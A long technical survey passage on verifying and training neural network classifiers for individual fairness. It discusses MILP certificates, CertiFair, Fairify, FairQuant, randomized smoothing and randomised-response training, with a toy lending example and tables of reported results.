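The network is fair for every δ of at least δ_max. Both the network and the fair metric can be nonlinear, so the method replaces them with linear conditions that allow everything the originals allow, and possibly more. The maximum of the resulting MILP, δ*, is therefore at least δ_max, which proves that the network is fair for every δ of at least δ*.

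The method first propagates bounds over the whole input space to find a range for each unit's input. It cuts this range into M pieces, so that the unit's activation function bends only one way within each piece, and encloses the function between straight lines. Where the curve bends downwards, the line joining its two ends lies below it, and the tangent at the midpoint lies above it. For example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0.5 at z = 0 to 0.88 at z = 2. The line between these points is up to 0.041 below the curve. Cutting the range at z = 1 reduces this error to at most 0.012. Binary variables in the MILP record which piece each unit is in. More pieces give a tighter bound but a larger program.

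A ReLU unit consists of two straight lines, so a verifier can encode it exactly. But a network that outputs a probability usually ends in a sigmoid, which is curved. A robustness verifier can ignore this curve because the decision depends only on whether the sigmoid's input, z, is positive. A verifier that compares two probabilities has to account for it, because the same change in z can change the probability by very different amounts. Raising z from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.23, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004.

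How the method encodes the metric depends on the metric's form. A weighted ℓ∞ distance limits each feature separately, so its conditions are already linear. Under a Mahalanobis distance, the differences between a person and everyone similar to them fill an ellipsoid. The method rotates the features to line up with the ellipsoid's axes and replaces the ellipsoid with the box around it. With two equally weighted features, the ellipsoid is a circle of radius ε, and the corners of the box are 1.41ε from the centre. With ten features, they are 3.16ε away. The MILP therefore includes some pairs of people who do not count as similar, which can make δ* too large but never too small. If the metric uses a neural network, the method encodes that network the same way it encodes the classifier.

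The solver can give a valid guarantee even if it is stopped early. As it works through combinations of the yes-or-no variables, it keeps an upper limit on the largest difference that any remaining combination could produce, and this limit falls over time. If the limit is 0.3 after three minutes, the network is certainly fair for δ = 0.3, even if the true maximum is 0.1. The solver also reports a lower limit, but it applies only to the approximate program, so it does not prove that the network's outputs for two real inputs differ by that much.

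Benussi and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units on four datasets, with a limit of 180 seconds per certificate. They removed the main sensitive features before training. The bound δ* grew with ε, as expected, and tended to shrink as they added layers. Looser approximations can't explain the decrease, since they would raise δ*. The researchers suggest that deeper networks depend less on the exact value of any one feature.

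Removing the sensitive features was not enough to obtain strong guarantees. For every network, δ* exceeded 0.5 once ε reached 0.25. Benussi and colleagues conclude that people this similar would receive different decisions, but δ* is an upper bound, so a value above 0.5 shows only that the method could not rule this out.

### Training against the solver

The same program can replace the gradient search in adversarial training. For each training point xᵢ, the solver fixes one member of the pair at xᵢ and finds the comparable person xᵢ* whose output differs most. The network then minimises

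λ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − λ) · |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ*)|,

where λ is 1 for the first half of training and 0.5 after that.

Benussi and colleagues compared this method with SenSR and with removing the sensitive features. They used ε = 0.2, a Mahalanobis metric, and networks with up to two hidden layers and 64 units. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified bound was on average 27,739 times smaller than with SenSR and 78,598 times smaller than with attribute removal. Balanced accuracy rose slightly. Training took about three hours on average.

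Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a bound 27,739 times smaller than another is at most about 0.00004. At least one of the MILP-trained networks must therefore have a bound that small, which is close to the solver's precision of 0.00001. By the chain argument, such a network gives almost everyone the same score. If 100 steps of length 0.2 are enough to link any two inputs, all its scores lie within 0.004 of each other. Its decisions can still be accurate if the cut-off falls inside this narrow range, but similar people can then get different decisions despite their nearly equal scores.

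Benussi and colleagues also write that their method is guaranteed to beat SenSR up to the distance used in training. The training step covers only people comparable to someone in the training data, so it can't guarantee anything for the rest of the input space. The global guarantee comes from certifying the network afterwards.

### CertiFair's product network

Khedr and Shoukry verify decisions instead of scores. CertiFair, their tool, combines the two copies into one larger *product network*. If W is the weight matrix of a layer, the corresponding layer of the product network has the matrix

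[ W 0 ]
[ 0 W ],

so the copies never mix. A final layer computes |h(x) − h(x′)|, where h is the yes-or-no decision. It outputs 0 if the two people get the same decision and 1 if they do not. ReLU units can calculate this, because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0).

The product network takes the two records, joined end to end, as a single input. Fairness is then a property of one network, so an existing verifier can search for an input that produces a 1. CertiFair uses the verifier PeregriNN, which encloses each uncertain ReLU unit in a triangle and refines this approximation until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The method is therefore sound and complete, given enough time.

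Two people count as similar if they differ by at most εᵢ on each feature i. Setting εᵢ to 0 for ordinary features and to the full range for sensitive ones gives dependency fairness. CertiFair divides the input space into one partition for each combination of categorical feature values and reports the share of partitions without a violation. A single violating pair disqualifies a whole partition, so a share of 60% does not mean that the network treats 40% of people unfairly.

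Khedr and Shoukry used this measure to test whether local certificates imply fairness across the whole input space. They trained several networks on Adult to be fair around the training points. One network had no violations around any training point when features could differ by 0.03, but only 66.0% of its partitions were free of violations. With a tolerance of 0.07, another network also had no local violations, but only 57.4% of its partitions were free of them. A third was fair around 81.4% of the training points but in only 6.4% of its partitions.

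The training in this experiment used a *local regulariser*, an extra term in the loss that adds, for each training point, an upper bound on the highest loss among similar people. Khedr and Shoukry propose a *global regulariser* that does not depend on where the training points are. Ideally, it would penalise the largest difference |f(x) − f(x′)| over all similar pairs. To make this easy to compute, they drop the similarity condition and penalise a bound on the largest difference between any two people.

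This is the bound of 10 from the example f(x) = x, where the correct answer was 0.1. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a bound of zero guarantees fairness, but the bound can reach zero only if everyone gets the same score, so the theorem covers no useful classifier. In practice, the penalty is a rough way to make the network's scores vary less with the input, and the verifier checks afterwards whether the resulting network is fair.

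The networks in the table have two hidden layers of 20 units each, or 30 for German. In the first four rows, only the sensitive attribute may differ. In the last four, numerical features may also differ slightly.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, local | Accuracy, global | Certified, ordinary | Certified, local | Certified, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 95.3% | 97.9% |
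| German | 75.3% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.6% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 86.5% | 70.1% |
| Adult, numerical | 84.6% | 83.8% | 82.3% | 6.4% | 61.9% | 100% |
| German, numerical | 75.3% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 8.6% | 86.4% | 95.1% |
| COMPAS, numerical | 68.3% | 63.2% | 65.1% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Law School, numerical | 87.6% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 6.9% | 78.5% | 51.9% |

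The paper's headline result, that global fairness "can be improved by 96 %", matches the first row, where the certified share of partitions rose by 96 percentage points, from 1.77% to 97.86%. The local regulariser raised the share almost as much there, and it did better than the global regulariser on Law School.

The 100% for Adult in the lower half means that the network passed in every partition, so its decisions depend only on the categorical features and not on age or working hours. This follows from the chain argument, which applies because the numerical features can vary in small steps within a partition. A partition therefore has no violation only if everyone in it gets the same decision. The network still classified 82.3% of the test records correctly.

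Stronger regularisation eventually reduces accuracy sharply. On the German dataset, with small numerical differences allowed, raising the penalty weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the certified share from 8.6% to 95.1%, while accuracy fell from 74.3% to 73.0%. A weight of 0.05 increased the certified share to 100%, but accuracy fell to 66.3%, lower than if every applicant were classified as a good risk.

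### Dividing the input space

Several verifiers check dependency fairness by dividing the input space into regions where the network is simpler. Dividing it by ordinary features doesn't separate any similar pair, because the two people in a pair have the same ordinary features.

Urban, Christakis and colleagues took this approach in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2020). Their tool, Libra, uses static analysis, which reasons about a program without running it. A forward pass divides the input space into pieces in which few ReLU units can switch on or off. For each piece, a backward pass starts from each possible decision, finds the inputs that could lead to it, and disregards their sensitive attributes. If the resulting sets of inputs for two decisions overlap, the network may be unfair there. For the toy lender that approves when x + 0.4s is at least 5, approval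 is possible for incomes of 4.6 or more and refusal for incomes below 5, so the overlap runs from 4.6 to 5. Processors can analyse the pieces in parallel.

Libra covers the whole space, but Biswas and Rajan note that it provides no counterexamples and can't check looser definitions of similarity. According to Kim and colleagues, it takes several hours on a network with 20 hidden units, even with multiple processors.

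Fairify, Biswas and Rajan's tool, uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The conditions describe two copies of the network that receive the same ordinary features, different sensitive attributes, and give different decisions. A solution is a violation. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is fair. Fairify prepares the problem in three steps:

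1. It divides the range of each large ordinary feature into parts, which gives 510 partitions for a bank marketing dataset, 201 for German and 16,000 for Adult.
2. In each partition, it finds hidden units that are always off and deletes them. This does not change the network's output there.
3. If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also deletes units that stayed off in 1,000 simulated inputs and look unimportant, then tries again.

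Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x + s − 8), where x is an income from 0 to 10 and s is 0 or 1. For incomes up to 3.5, the unit is always off, so Fairify can delete it. For incomes of at least 4, it is always on, so it can be replaced by the linear formula 2x + s − 8. The solver has to consider both cases only for incomes between 3.5 and 4.

The deletions in the third step can change the network's output, so a proof that relies on them holds for the reduced network but not necessarily for the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers deploy the reduced network instead, and they measured no loss of accuracy.

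Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks of 10 to 318 neurons, including 16 from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work. Without Fairify's preparation, the solver settled only one of the 25 within 30 hours. With it, they report that "19 out of 25 models were verified" in 30 minutes each. Here "verified" means that the solver reached an answer, which in all 19 cases was a violation. Zhang and Sun are therefore right to restate the result as 19 falsified, 6 undecided and none proved fair. Biswas and Rajan then gave the remaining six networks twice as much time and smaller partitions. Three more were found unfair, which makes 22 falsified and 3 undecided.

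One pair is enough to falsify a network, however unusual the people are. In the paper's example from Adult, the solver found two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week, are identical except for race, and receive different predictions. A verdict of unfairness also doesn't show how widespread the problem is. One falsified German network had violations in only 2 of the 201 partitions and was proved fair in the other 199.

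### Measuring the share that is provably fair

FairQuant, Kim and colleagues' tool, addresses this by computing how much of the input space is provably fair. For two groups, it works as follows:

1. It bounds the network's output separately for each group over the whole region, using linear formulas.
2. If both groups are certain to get the same decision, it marks the region as fair. If they are certain to get opposite decisions, it marks it as unfair.
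3. Otherwise, it splits the region in half along the feature with the greatest estimated influence on the output, and starts again with each half.

For the toy lender, with incomes from 0 to 10, the first split puts incomes of 5 and above in a region where both groups are approved. After three more splits, incomes below 4.375 are provably fair too. After a fifth split, incomes from about 4.69 up to 5 are provably unfair, and those from 4.375 to 4.69 are still undecided. So 93.75% of the space is provably fair, 3.125% is provably unfair and 3.125% is undecided. The true shares are 96% fair and 4% unfair, and more splits would bring the bounds closer to them.

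FairQuant can bound the groups separately because it needs only their decisions. Scores can vary widely within a region as long as they all stay on the same side of the cut-off. Near the cut-off, the method has to keep splitting regions. It stops splitting a region after 20 splits, when the region is about a millionth of the space, or from 15 splits onwards if random sampling finds a violation in it.

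Kim and colleagues ran it on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven of their own, four of which are larger than any of Fairify's. It found violations in all 32, including the three that Fairify had left undecided.

| Dataset | Networks | Hidden neurons | Provably fair share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 8 | 18 to 300 | 83.7% to 96.4% | 0.4 to 71 seconds |
| German | 5 | 9 to 124 | 32.7% to 99.8% | 0.3 to 32 seconds |
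| Adult | 12 | 10 to 200 | 19.1% to 91.1% | 1 second to 8 minutes |
| COMPAS | 7 | 24 to 10,000 | 97.3% to 98.2% | 0.01 to 101 seconds |

On the first three datasets, FairQuant never showed that a whole region was unfair, so everything outside the fair share is undecided. For the Adult network with a fair share of 19.1%, the unfair share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 80.9%. The shares also measure the volume of the input space rather than the proportion of people, although Kim and colleagues say one could weight the regions by population.

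### When one can simply try every input

The COMPAS dataset has only six features, each with few values, so the result for the network with 10,000 hidden neurons is weaker evidence than it appears that FairQuant scales far better than its rivals. For one of the COMPAS networks, Kim and colleagues report 17 violations, or 2.72% of the input space, which implies that the space contains only about 624 pairs of records. A computer could run even the largest network on all 1,248 records and compare the decisions without a verifier.

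Trying every input is the simplest complete method for verifying dependency fairness on discrete data. The time it takes is proportional to the number of possible records and to the time needed to run the network once. A small network with many fine-grained features is therefore harder to check than a large network with a few coarse ones. At a million records per second, the smallest of Du and Chen's eight datasets would take nine seconds and the largest about 130 years. The method does not work for truly continuous features, because their possible values cannot all be listed.

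### Ignoring uncertain decisions

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, object that under definitions like CertiFair's, decisions can change only when a category changes. Their alternative lets decisions change near the cut-off, provided the network is unsure there. The *confidence* of a network is the probability it gives to its chosen class. For a threshold κ, they require that, for all similar x and x′,

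if the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ get the same decision.

The verifier must now handle probabilities as well as decisions. Athavale and colleagues again use two copies of the network, and they use 35 straight segments to approximate the function that computes the probabilities. They report that this approximation causes no error in their results when there are two classes. With three classes, as in their COMPAS network, the confidence can be off by about 0.17, so to certify the network at a given threshold, they have to run the check at a threshold 0.17 lower.

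They tested networks with up to 50 neurons. For the German dataset, they proved fairness with respect to sex in 10 seconds and age in 11, both with κ = 0.5. Confidence is never below 0.5 when there are two classes, so this restriction excludes almost nothing and the result is close to an unconditional proof. However, the network's accuracy was 71%, about the same as approving everyone.

COMPAS was harder to verify. With sex as the sensitive attribute, the verifier found violations at every confidence level. With ethnicity, it found violations at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, and proved fairness only at 0.999, after 171 minutes. When Athavale and colleagues ran the network on the counterexample, its confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair at 0.999, but whether it is fair between those values is unknown. The proof covers only decisions made with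 at least 99.9% confidence.

The choice of κ can also hide plain discrimination. Suppose the toy lender turns its score into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with z = x + 0.4s − 5. For incomes from 4.6 up to 5, where s alone determines the decision, z stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so the confidence never exceeds 0.6. With κ = 0.6 and only s allowed to differ, the lender therefore passes. Multiplying z by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but raises the confidence in this band to as much as 0.98, and the lender fails.

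Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence everywhere passes automatically. They reply that nobody wants an accurate network that is always unsure, and that making confidence match accuracy is a separate research field. Such a certificate is therefore informative only together with the share of real decisions whose confidence exceeds κ.

### How large a network can be verified?

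Published claims conflict on how large a network can be certified. Benussi and colleagues write that their method certifies networks of up to thousands of neurons, whereas Wicker, Piratia and Weller give a figure of a few dozen, although Wicker co-wrote both papers.

Both can be right, because they may refer to different things. The MILP method yields a valid upper limit whenever the solver stops, so it always produces some certificate, even for a large network. But that limit may be far from the true maximum, because the time needed to reach a given precision can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Training is even harder, because the solver has to run for every training point in every pass through the data. Khedr and Shoukry report that training a single layer of 100 neurons this way takes nine hours. They trained much larger networks with CertiFair in under 20 minutes, but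 that time covers only training with a penalty that takes little compute and excludes proving that the result is fair.

Other estimates are closer to Wicker's. Kim and colleagues found that Fairify could certify only networks of up to about 100 neurons. DeepGemini, like Fairify, is a verifier based on an exact solver, and its developers tested it on networks with up to about 250 hidden neurons.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved the search for violations more than it has extended what can be proved. Akash and colleagues use a MILP over two copies of a network, and this can prove that no pair of inputs violates dependency fairness. To prove that a person's scores never form more than k distinct groups, they would need k + 1 copies. They consider this intractable for large k and switch to random search. The tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* can also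 prove that a network has no violations, but only if it explores every path through the network, and the number of paths is its main obstacle. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* instead builds classifiers from logic gates with binary inputs and checks a version of Athavale and colleagues' confidence-based definition. Ma and colleagues provide guarantees only around chosen repair points.

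FairQuant proved 87% of the input space fair for a network with 300 hidden neurons, the largest in its tests among those too complex to check by trying every input. The complete proofs of dependency fairness are for smaller networks. CertiFair's two COMPAS networks have 40 hidden neurons each, and Athavale and colleagues' German network has at most 50.

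## Can a classifier be built to be fair at every input?

A developer can try to build a classifier that cannot have fairness violations, instead of searching a finished one for them. This is easy for dependency fairness, because the developer can leave out the sensitive attribute.

### Leaving out the sensitive attribute

A network that never receives s satisfies dependency fairness at every input, because f(x, s₁) and f(x, s₂) are then the same calculation. This holds for networks of any size and needs no verifier.

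Lenders already build models without protected attributes. Sharma (2026), writing from the lending company Upstart in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes this as the usual way developers try to avoid "disparate treatment", the legal term for basing decisions on protected attributes or on stand-ins for them. But ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, add the names on résumés and browsing histories to the list.

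Suppose the toy lender stops using s but gives a bonus for living in certain postcodes. It approves a loan if x + 0.4p is at least 5, where p is 1 in those postcodes and 0 elsewhere. At every income, 90% of people with s = 1 live in the bonus postcodes, compared with 10% of people with s = 0. Changing only s never changes a decision. But among applicants with incomes from 4.6 up to 5, the lender approves 90% of those with s = 1 and 10% of those with s = 0. When it used s directly, the shares were 100% and 0%, so most of the discrimination remains.

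This lender is unfair under a metric that gives weight 0 to postcode as well as to s. Two applicants with incomes of 4.8 and different postcodes are then at distance 0, but only one gets the loan. Removing the attribute also gave the weakest certified results in experiments by Benussi and colleagues, whose metric accounted for such correlations.

The lender could delete the postcode as well. Under a weighted metric, a classifier that receives only the features with positive weight treats any two people at distance 0 alike. But it is difficult to know which features to delete. Ceccon and colleagues measure how much the remaining features reveal about the sensitive attribute by training a second classifier to predict it from them. The second classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. In the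 example, a classifier using postcode alone scores 0.9, and guessing scores 0.5. Their experiments suggest that proxies such as postcode do the most harm when the training labels are also biased against the disadvantaged group.

Sharma tests features one at a time, looking for any value or range of values that is much more common in one group. In the example, p = 1 is nine times as common among people with s = 1. Whether that makes postcode a proxy depends on a threshold the lender chooses. Testing single features also misses combinations. If s is 1 exactly when two yes-or-no features differ, the two features together determine s, even if neither is informative alone.

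Deleting a proxy can also remove useful information. The length of someone's credit history is related to their age, but it also helps predict whether they will repay a loan. Sharma suggests adjusting such features instead of deleting them, for example by capping the length of the history. The equivalent compromise in a fair metric is to give the feature a small positive weight. To satisfy such a metric at every input, a classifier must limit how much each feature can affect its output.

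### Randomized smoothing

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, obtain this limit by adding noise. They start with any classifier f, however unfair, and replace it by a smoothed classifier h. For a person with features x, h(x) is the probability that f approves x + t, where t is random noise:

h(x) = Pr[f(x + t) = approve].

This probability is a fixed number for each x, so h itself is not random. With more than two classes, h gives a probability for each class.

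They prove two theorems about how to choose the noise:

- *Gaussian smoothing.* Let d be a weighted ℓ2 distance with weights θᵢ. If the noise on each feature i is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/(2πθᵢ), independently of the others, then |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for all x and x′ and for every two-class f.
- *Laplace smoothing.* Let d be any weighted ℓp distance. If the noise has a density proportional to exp(−2d(0, t)), then the statistical distance between h(x) and h(x′) is at most d(x, x′), for all x and x′ and for every f with any number of classes.

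The conclusion is Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition.

The lender that ignores s approves applicants with incomes of at least 5. If income has a weight of 0.25, the distance between two applicants is half the difference in their incomes, and the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. Applicants with incomes of 4.95 and 5.05 are then at distance 0.05, and their approval probabilities are 47.5% and 52.5%. A cut-off drawn at random between 4 and 6 would give the same probabilities.

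### Why the guarantee holds everywhere

The proof for Laplace noise is short. Take two people x and x′ at distance d, and write c for e²ᵈ.

1. To land on a given point z, the noise must be z − x for the first person and z − x′ for the second. By the triangle inequality, the sizes of these two moves differ by at most d.
2. The density falls exponentially with the size of the move, so the second person lands on z with at most c times the density of the first. The same is true with the two people exchanged.
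3. Adding up over all the points that f approves, one person's approval probability is at most c times the other's. The same limit applies to the probabilities of refusal.
4. With two classes, the largest gap these limits allow is between 1/(c + 1) and c/(c + 1). It equals (c − 1)/(c + 1), which is never more than d.

If d is 0.1, for example, c is 1.22, and the two probabilities can be no further apart than about 45% and 55%. For more than two classes, Yeom and Fredrikson take the same limit from a result in differential privacy, a field that uses noise to hide individual records.

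The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that with Gaussian noise the worst possible f divides the input space along a straight boundary, approving on one side and refusing on the other. Only noise perpendicular to the boundary then matters, so the difference between the two probabilities is the area of a strip under a bell curve. This area is at most the strip's width times the curve's peak height, and the variances in the theorem make that product equal to d.

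Neither argument depends on where x is or on what f does there. The usual certificates from randomized smoothing do depend on x. If the smoothed probability of a class at x is p, then its probability at any point a distance r away lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives these bounds for an arbitrary classifier. The most likely of two classes therefore can't change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). For the smoothed lender, the radius is 2 at an income of 7 but only 0.1 at an income of 5.1, and it shrinks to nothing at the cut-off.

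The fairness theorem uses the same bounds but takes the worst case over p, which is p = 1/2, where the bounds change fastest. Their slope there is 1/(σ√(2π)), or 0.5 for the lender, so the probability can change no faster than this at any income.

Later fairness work has mostly returned to certificates with a radius. Peychev and colleagues use them in LASSI to certify one photograph at a time, and *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) uses them to audit individual fairness under weighted metrics. Both methods return the most likely class, which a lender can use directly as a decision.

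### From probabilities to decisions

Turning the probabilities into decisions by taking the most likely class removes the guarantee. The smoothed lender would refuse the applicant with a 47.5% chance and approve the one with 52.5%. Yeom and Fredrikson say explicitly that this step is incompatible with individual fairness. By the chain argument, no choice of noise can help, because the smoothed probability must cross 50% somewhere unless the lender gives everyone the same decision.

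To keep the guarantee, the lender has to make each decision at random, which has the drawbacks described earlier. It could instead randomly draw one fixed classifier and use it for everyone. Wu and colleagues examine an existing method for doing this that uses a hash function to give each applicant a separate, seemingly random cut-off. The method preserves the overall approval rate well, but they construct fair classifiers for which it gives any two people different decisions with a probability of nearly one half.

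A single randomly drawn cut-off, shared by all inputs, preserves fairness on average over the draw, but only if it can take any value. Wu and colleagues prove that if the classifier is drawn from k equally likely ones, not all constant, then whatever multiple of the distance between inputs is allowed, some pair's chance of getting different decisions exceeds it by roughly 1/k. With 100 equally likely cut-offs, some arbitrarily close pair would therefore have at least about a 1% chance of getting different decisions.

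### Sampling the output

Even the probabilities are only approximate in practice. No formula gives h(x) for a neural network, so the program adds noise to the applicant's features n times, runs f each time and reports the share of approvals. For two classes, Yeom and Fredrikson prove that for any given pair of people

|ĥ(x) − ĥ(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + a

except with a probability of at most 4·exp(−na²), where ĥ is the sampled version of h and a is the slack. With 100,000 samples and a slack of 0.01, this failure probability is 0.00018.

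The limit applies to one pair chosen in advance. A dataset of 45,000 people has about a billion pairs, and the theorem would allow about 180,000 of them to fail. The failure probability falls very fast as n grows, and about 270,000 samples are enough to be 99% sure that all billion pairs are within the slack. This requires running the network 270,000 times per applicant, which is feasible for small networks.

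If each input gets fresh noise, no number of samples extends this guarantee to all of the infinitely many possible inputs. Using the same noise for every input avoids some of the random differences, but the output is then an average of n yes-or-no answers, so it is always a multiple of 1/n. By the chain argument, the output is either constant or jumps by at least 1/n somewhere. With 100,000 samples, this minimum jump is only 0.00001.

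### The noise that a sensitive attribute needs

The method becomes less practical as the fairness requirement gets stricter. Suppose s is 0 or 1, and changing it may move the approval probability by at most 0.05. The weight on s must then be 0.05², or 0.0025, and the Gaussian noise must have a standard deviation of about 8. For a limit of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 40. Dependency fairness requires a weight of exactly 0, so the noise would have to be infinitely wide, and no such distribution exists.

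Noise with a standard deviation of 8 hides s almost completely. If the two groups are equally large, someone who sees only the noisy value can guess the original correctly 52.5% of the time. But the noise can also make the lender's decisions less reliable. The original toy lender multiplies s by 0.4, so this noise adds noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 to its score. Even without noise on income, its chance of approving an applicant with an income of 7 and s = 0 falls from 100% to 73%, and an applicant with an income of 3 now has a 27% chance of approval.

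Training f on noisy data reduces this problem, because f can learn that the noisy attribute is useless and ignore it. A developer who expects this can simply delete s and smooth only the other features. Smoothing is still useful for proxies such as length of credit history, which the metric allows to have some influence.

### Accuracy on four datasets

Yeom and Fredrikson tested smoothing on networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. They used five numerical features from Adult, eight features from COMPAS, and eight from the Strategic Subject List, a Chicago police dataset of scores for people's risk of being involved in a shooting. In the fourth dataset, Seizure, each input consists of 178 readings of a person's brain activity over one second, and the task is to tell whether the person is having a seizure.

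The experiments show a clear gain over logistic regression, a much simpler model, on only one of these datasets, Seizure. On Adult, COMPAS and the police data, the unsmoothed network's accuracy was within 1.5% of the logistic regression's, and the Gaussian-smoothed network performed about as well as the logistic regression. On Seizure, the unsmoothed network reached 96.6% accuracy and the logistic regression 82.2%. The Gaussian-smoothed network stayed within 0.2% of the unsmoothed one under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 metrics.

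A logistic regression satisfies a Lipschitz condition without added noise, because raising a feature by one unit changes the predicted probability by at most a quarter of that feature's coefficient. On the first three datasets, a lender could therefore get a similar guarantee at similar accuracy from a logistic regression, which needs no sampling. The network did much better on Seizure, but that task is medical detection, not deciding how to treat comparable applicants.

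The accuracies also count the most likely class as the answer, and a classifier that decides this way does not have the guarantee. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore also measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct class. This is the expected accuracy if the lender drew each decision at random according to the model's probabilities.

The choice of metric also makes the test easier. The paper looks for metrics that fit a given model, and its experiments take the weights from the logistic regression, scaled so that the average weight is 1. Features that predict the outcome well therefore get large weights and little noise. If the logistic regression relied on a proxy, the metric would allow the smoothed network to rely on it too. When a feature's weight is 1, a one-unit change in that feature may change the probability by up to 1, which is no restriction.

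Laplace noise gave worse results than Gaussian noise, even under ℓ1 metrics. Yeom and Fredrikson attribute this to its heavier tails, which mean that f is more often evaluated at points very unlike the applicant. The effect grows with the number of features. For 178 features under an ℓ2 metric with all weights equal to 1, their formulas imply that Laplace noise moves a point by 89 on average, and Gaussian noise by about 5.3.

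### Is this a weak guarantee?

Benussi and colleagues write that this method gives "only (weak) guarantees on model statistics". Wicker and colleagues call smoothing guarantees, including LASSI's, "much weaker" than those from mixed-integer programs.

This accurately describes the sampled classifier, whose guarantee can fail by chance. But doubling the samples from 100,000 to 200,000 is enough to reduce that chance from 0.00018 to about 8 in a billion for a given pair. The theorems about h itself are not statistical and hold for every pair of inputs and a network of any size, whereas tight bounds for large networks are hard to get with the MILP method.

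Other advantages of the MILP method are that it certifies the network the lender already uses and can show that this network is much fairer than the metric requires. The smoothing theorems give a limit that holds for the worst possible f, so it is the same whether a network's output depends heavily on postcodes or not at all.

### Keeping a network fair while it learns

Zhang and Sun return to dependency fairness and keep the sensitive attribute as an input. Their method starts with a network that is provably fair but not yet useful, then trains it in a way meant to preserve fairness at every step.

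A network whose weights are all zero is fair because it gives everyone the same output, but it can hardly learn. Zhang and Sun instead start from tiny random weights, such as 0.00005 or −0.00005, and check the result with the verifier Fairify. It proved all six of their starting networks fair, in between 2.3 and 38.1 minutes. This was easy because the networks had not learned anything. Their accuracies on Adult, COMPAS, Health and Law School (75.4%, 55.6%, 68.0% and 73.7%) exactly match the shares of the more common class that Ruoss and colleagues report for their test sets, so a network would get the same scores by predicting that class for everyone.

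For comparison, Fairify ran for 178.1 minutes on a trained Adult network and processed only 21 of its 16,000 partitions. It found violations in 15 and could not determine whether the other six had any.

Training then uses *randomised response*, a technique from surveys on embarrassing questions in which people sometimes answer at random so that their answers can't be held against them. Each time the program processes a training record, it keeps the true sensitive attribute with probability q and otherwise replaces it with another value. It averages the gradients over several such draws and updates the weights as usual. The aim is to choose q so that the updates do not favour any value of s.

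### The comparison on six datasets

Zhang and Sun compared their networks with ordinary training, LCIFR, the MILP training of Benussi and colleagues, and the distributional training of Wicker and colleagues, which penalises a bound on the violation around the training data. For each test record, they checked whether changing the sensitive attribute changed the decision. Each table cell gives the share of test records whose decision did not change, followed by the accuracy.

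| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary | LCIFR | MILP | Distributional | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 96.8% / 83.3% | 100% / 83.1% | 92.8% / 76.2% | 100% / 82.1% | 100% / 83.2% |
| Adult, race | 96.6% / 83.3% | 100% / 83.2% | 99.2% / 78.2% | 100% / 83.2% | 100% / 83.2% |
| Adult, sex | 96.4% / 83.3% | 100% / 83.1% | 94.7% / 83.1% | 99.7% / 83.2% | 100% / 83.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 84.2% / 89.0% | 99.9% / 88.5% | 96.9% / 88.0% | 100% / 87.9% | 100% / 88.5% |
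| German, age | 88.5% / 75.5% | 100% / 74.5% | 83.5% / 75.0% | 100% / 70.5% | 100% / 75.5% |
| German, sex | 87.0% / 75.5% | 100% / 75.0% | 90.0% / 75.0% | 100% / 70.5% | 100% / 75.0% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.1% / 72.5% | 100% / 66.4% | 95.7% / 56.0% | 100% / 55.4% | 100% / 67.8% |
| Health, sex | 64.1% / 80.7% | 99.1% / 80.9% | 96.6% / 70.1% | 100% / 68.9% | 100% / 80.7% |
| Law School, sex | 25.6% / 84.4% | 51.1% / 84.4% | 98.6% / 75.7% | 90.4% / 84.0% | 100% / 84.4% |

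Only randomised response passed on every record in every row. Its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points below that of ordinary training on average, and most of the loss came from COMPAS. Randomised response took 122 seconds for a hundred passes through the Adult training data, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds.

The most striking row, Law School, is doubtful. Ruoss and colleagues had reported the same two figures, 25.6% for ordinary training and 51.1% for LCIFR, with the same accuracies. Those figures were the shares of students with a certificate, which are only lower limits on the shares treated fairly, and their definition let both race and sex change. If Zhang and Sun reused them, the row compares lower limits for two methods with a direct test of their own method, and their conclusion that ordinary training treats more than 74% of the students unfairly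 would be unfounded.

Some of the other perfect scores mean little. For example, distributional training reached 100% on COMPAS, but its accuracy was 55.4%, about what always giving the same answer would achieve. The rival methods are also designed for other goals that this test does not measure, such as giving similar scores to people who differ slightly in several features.

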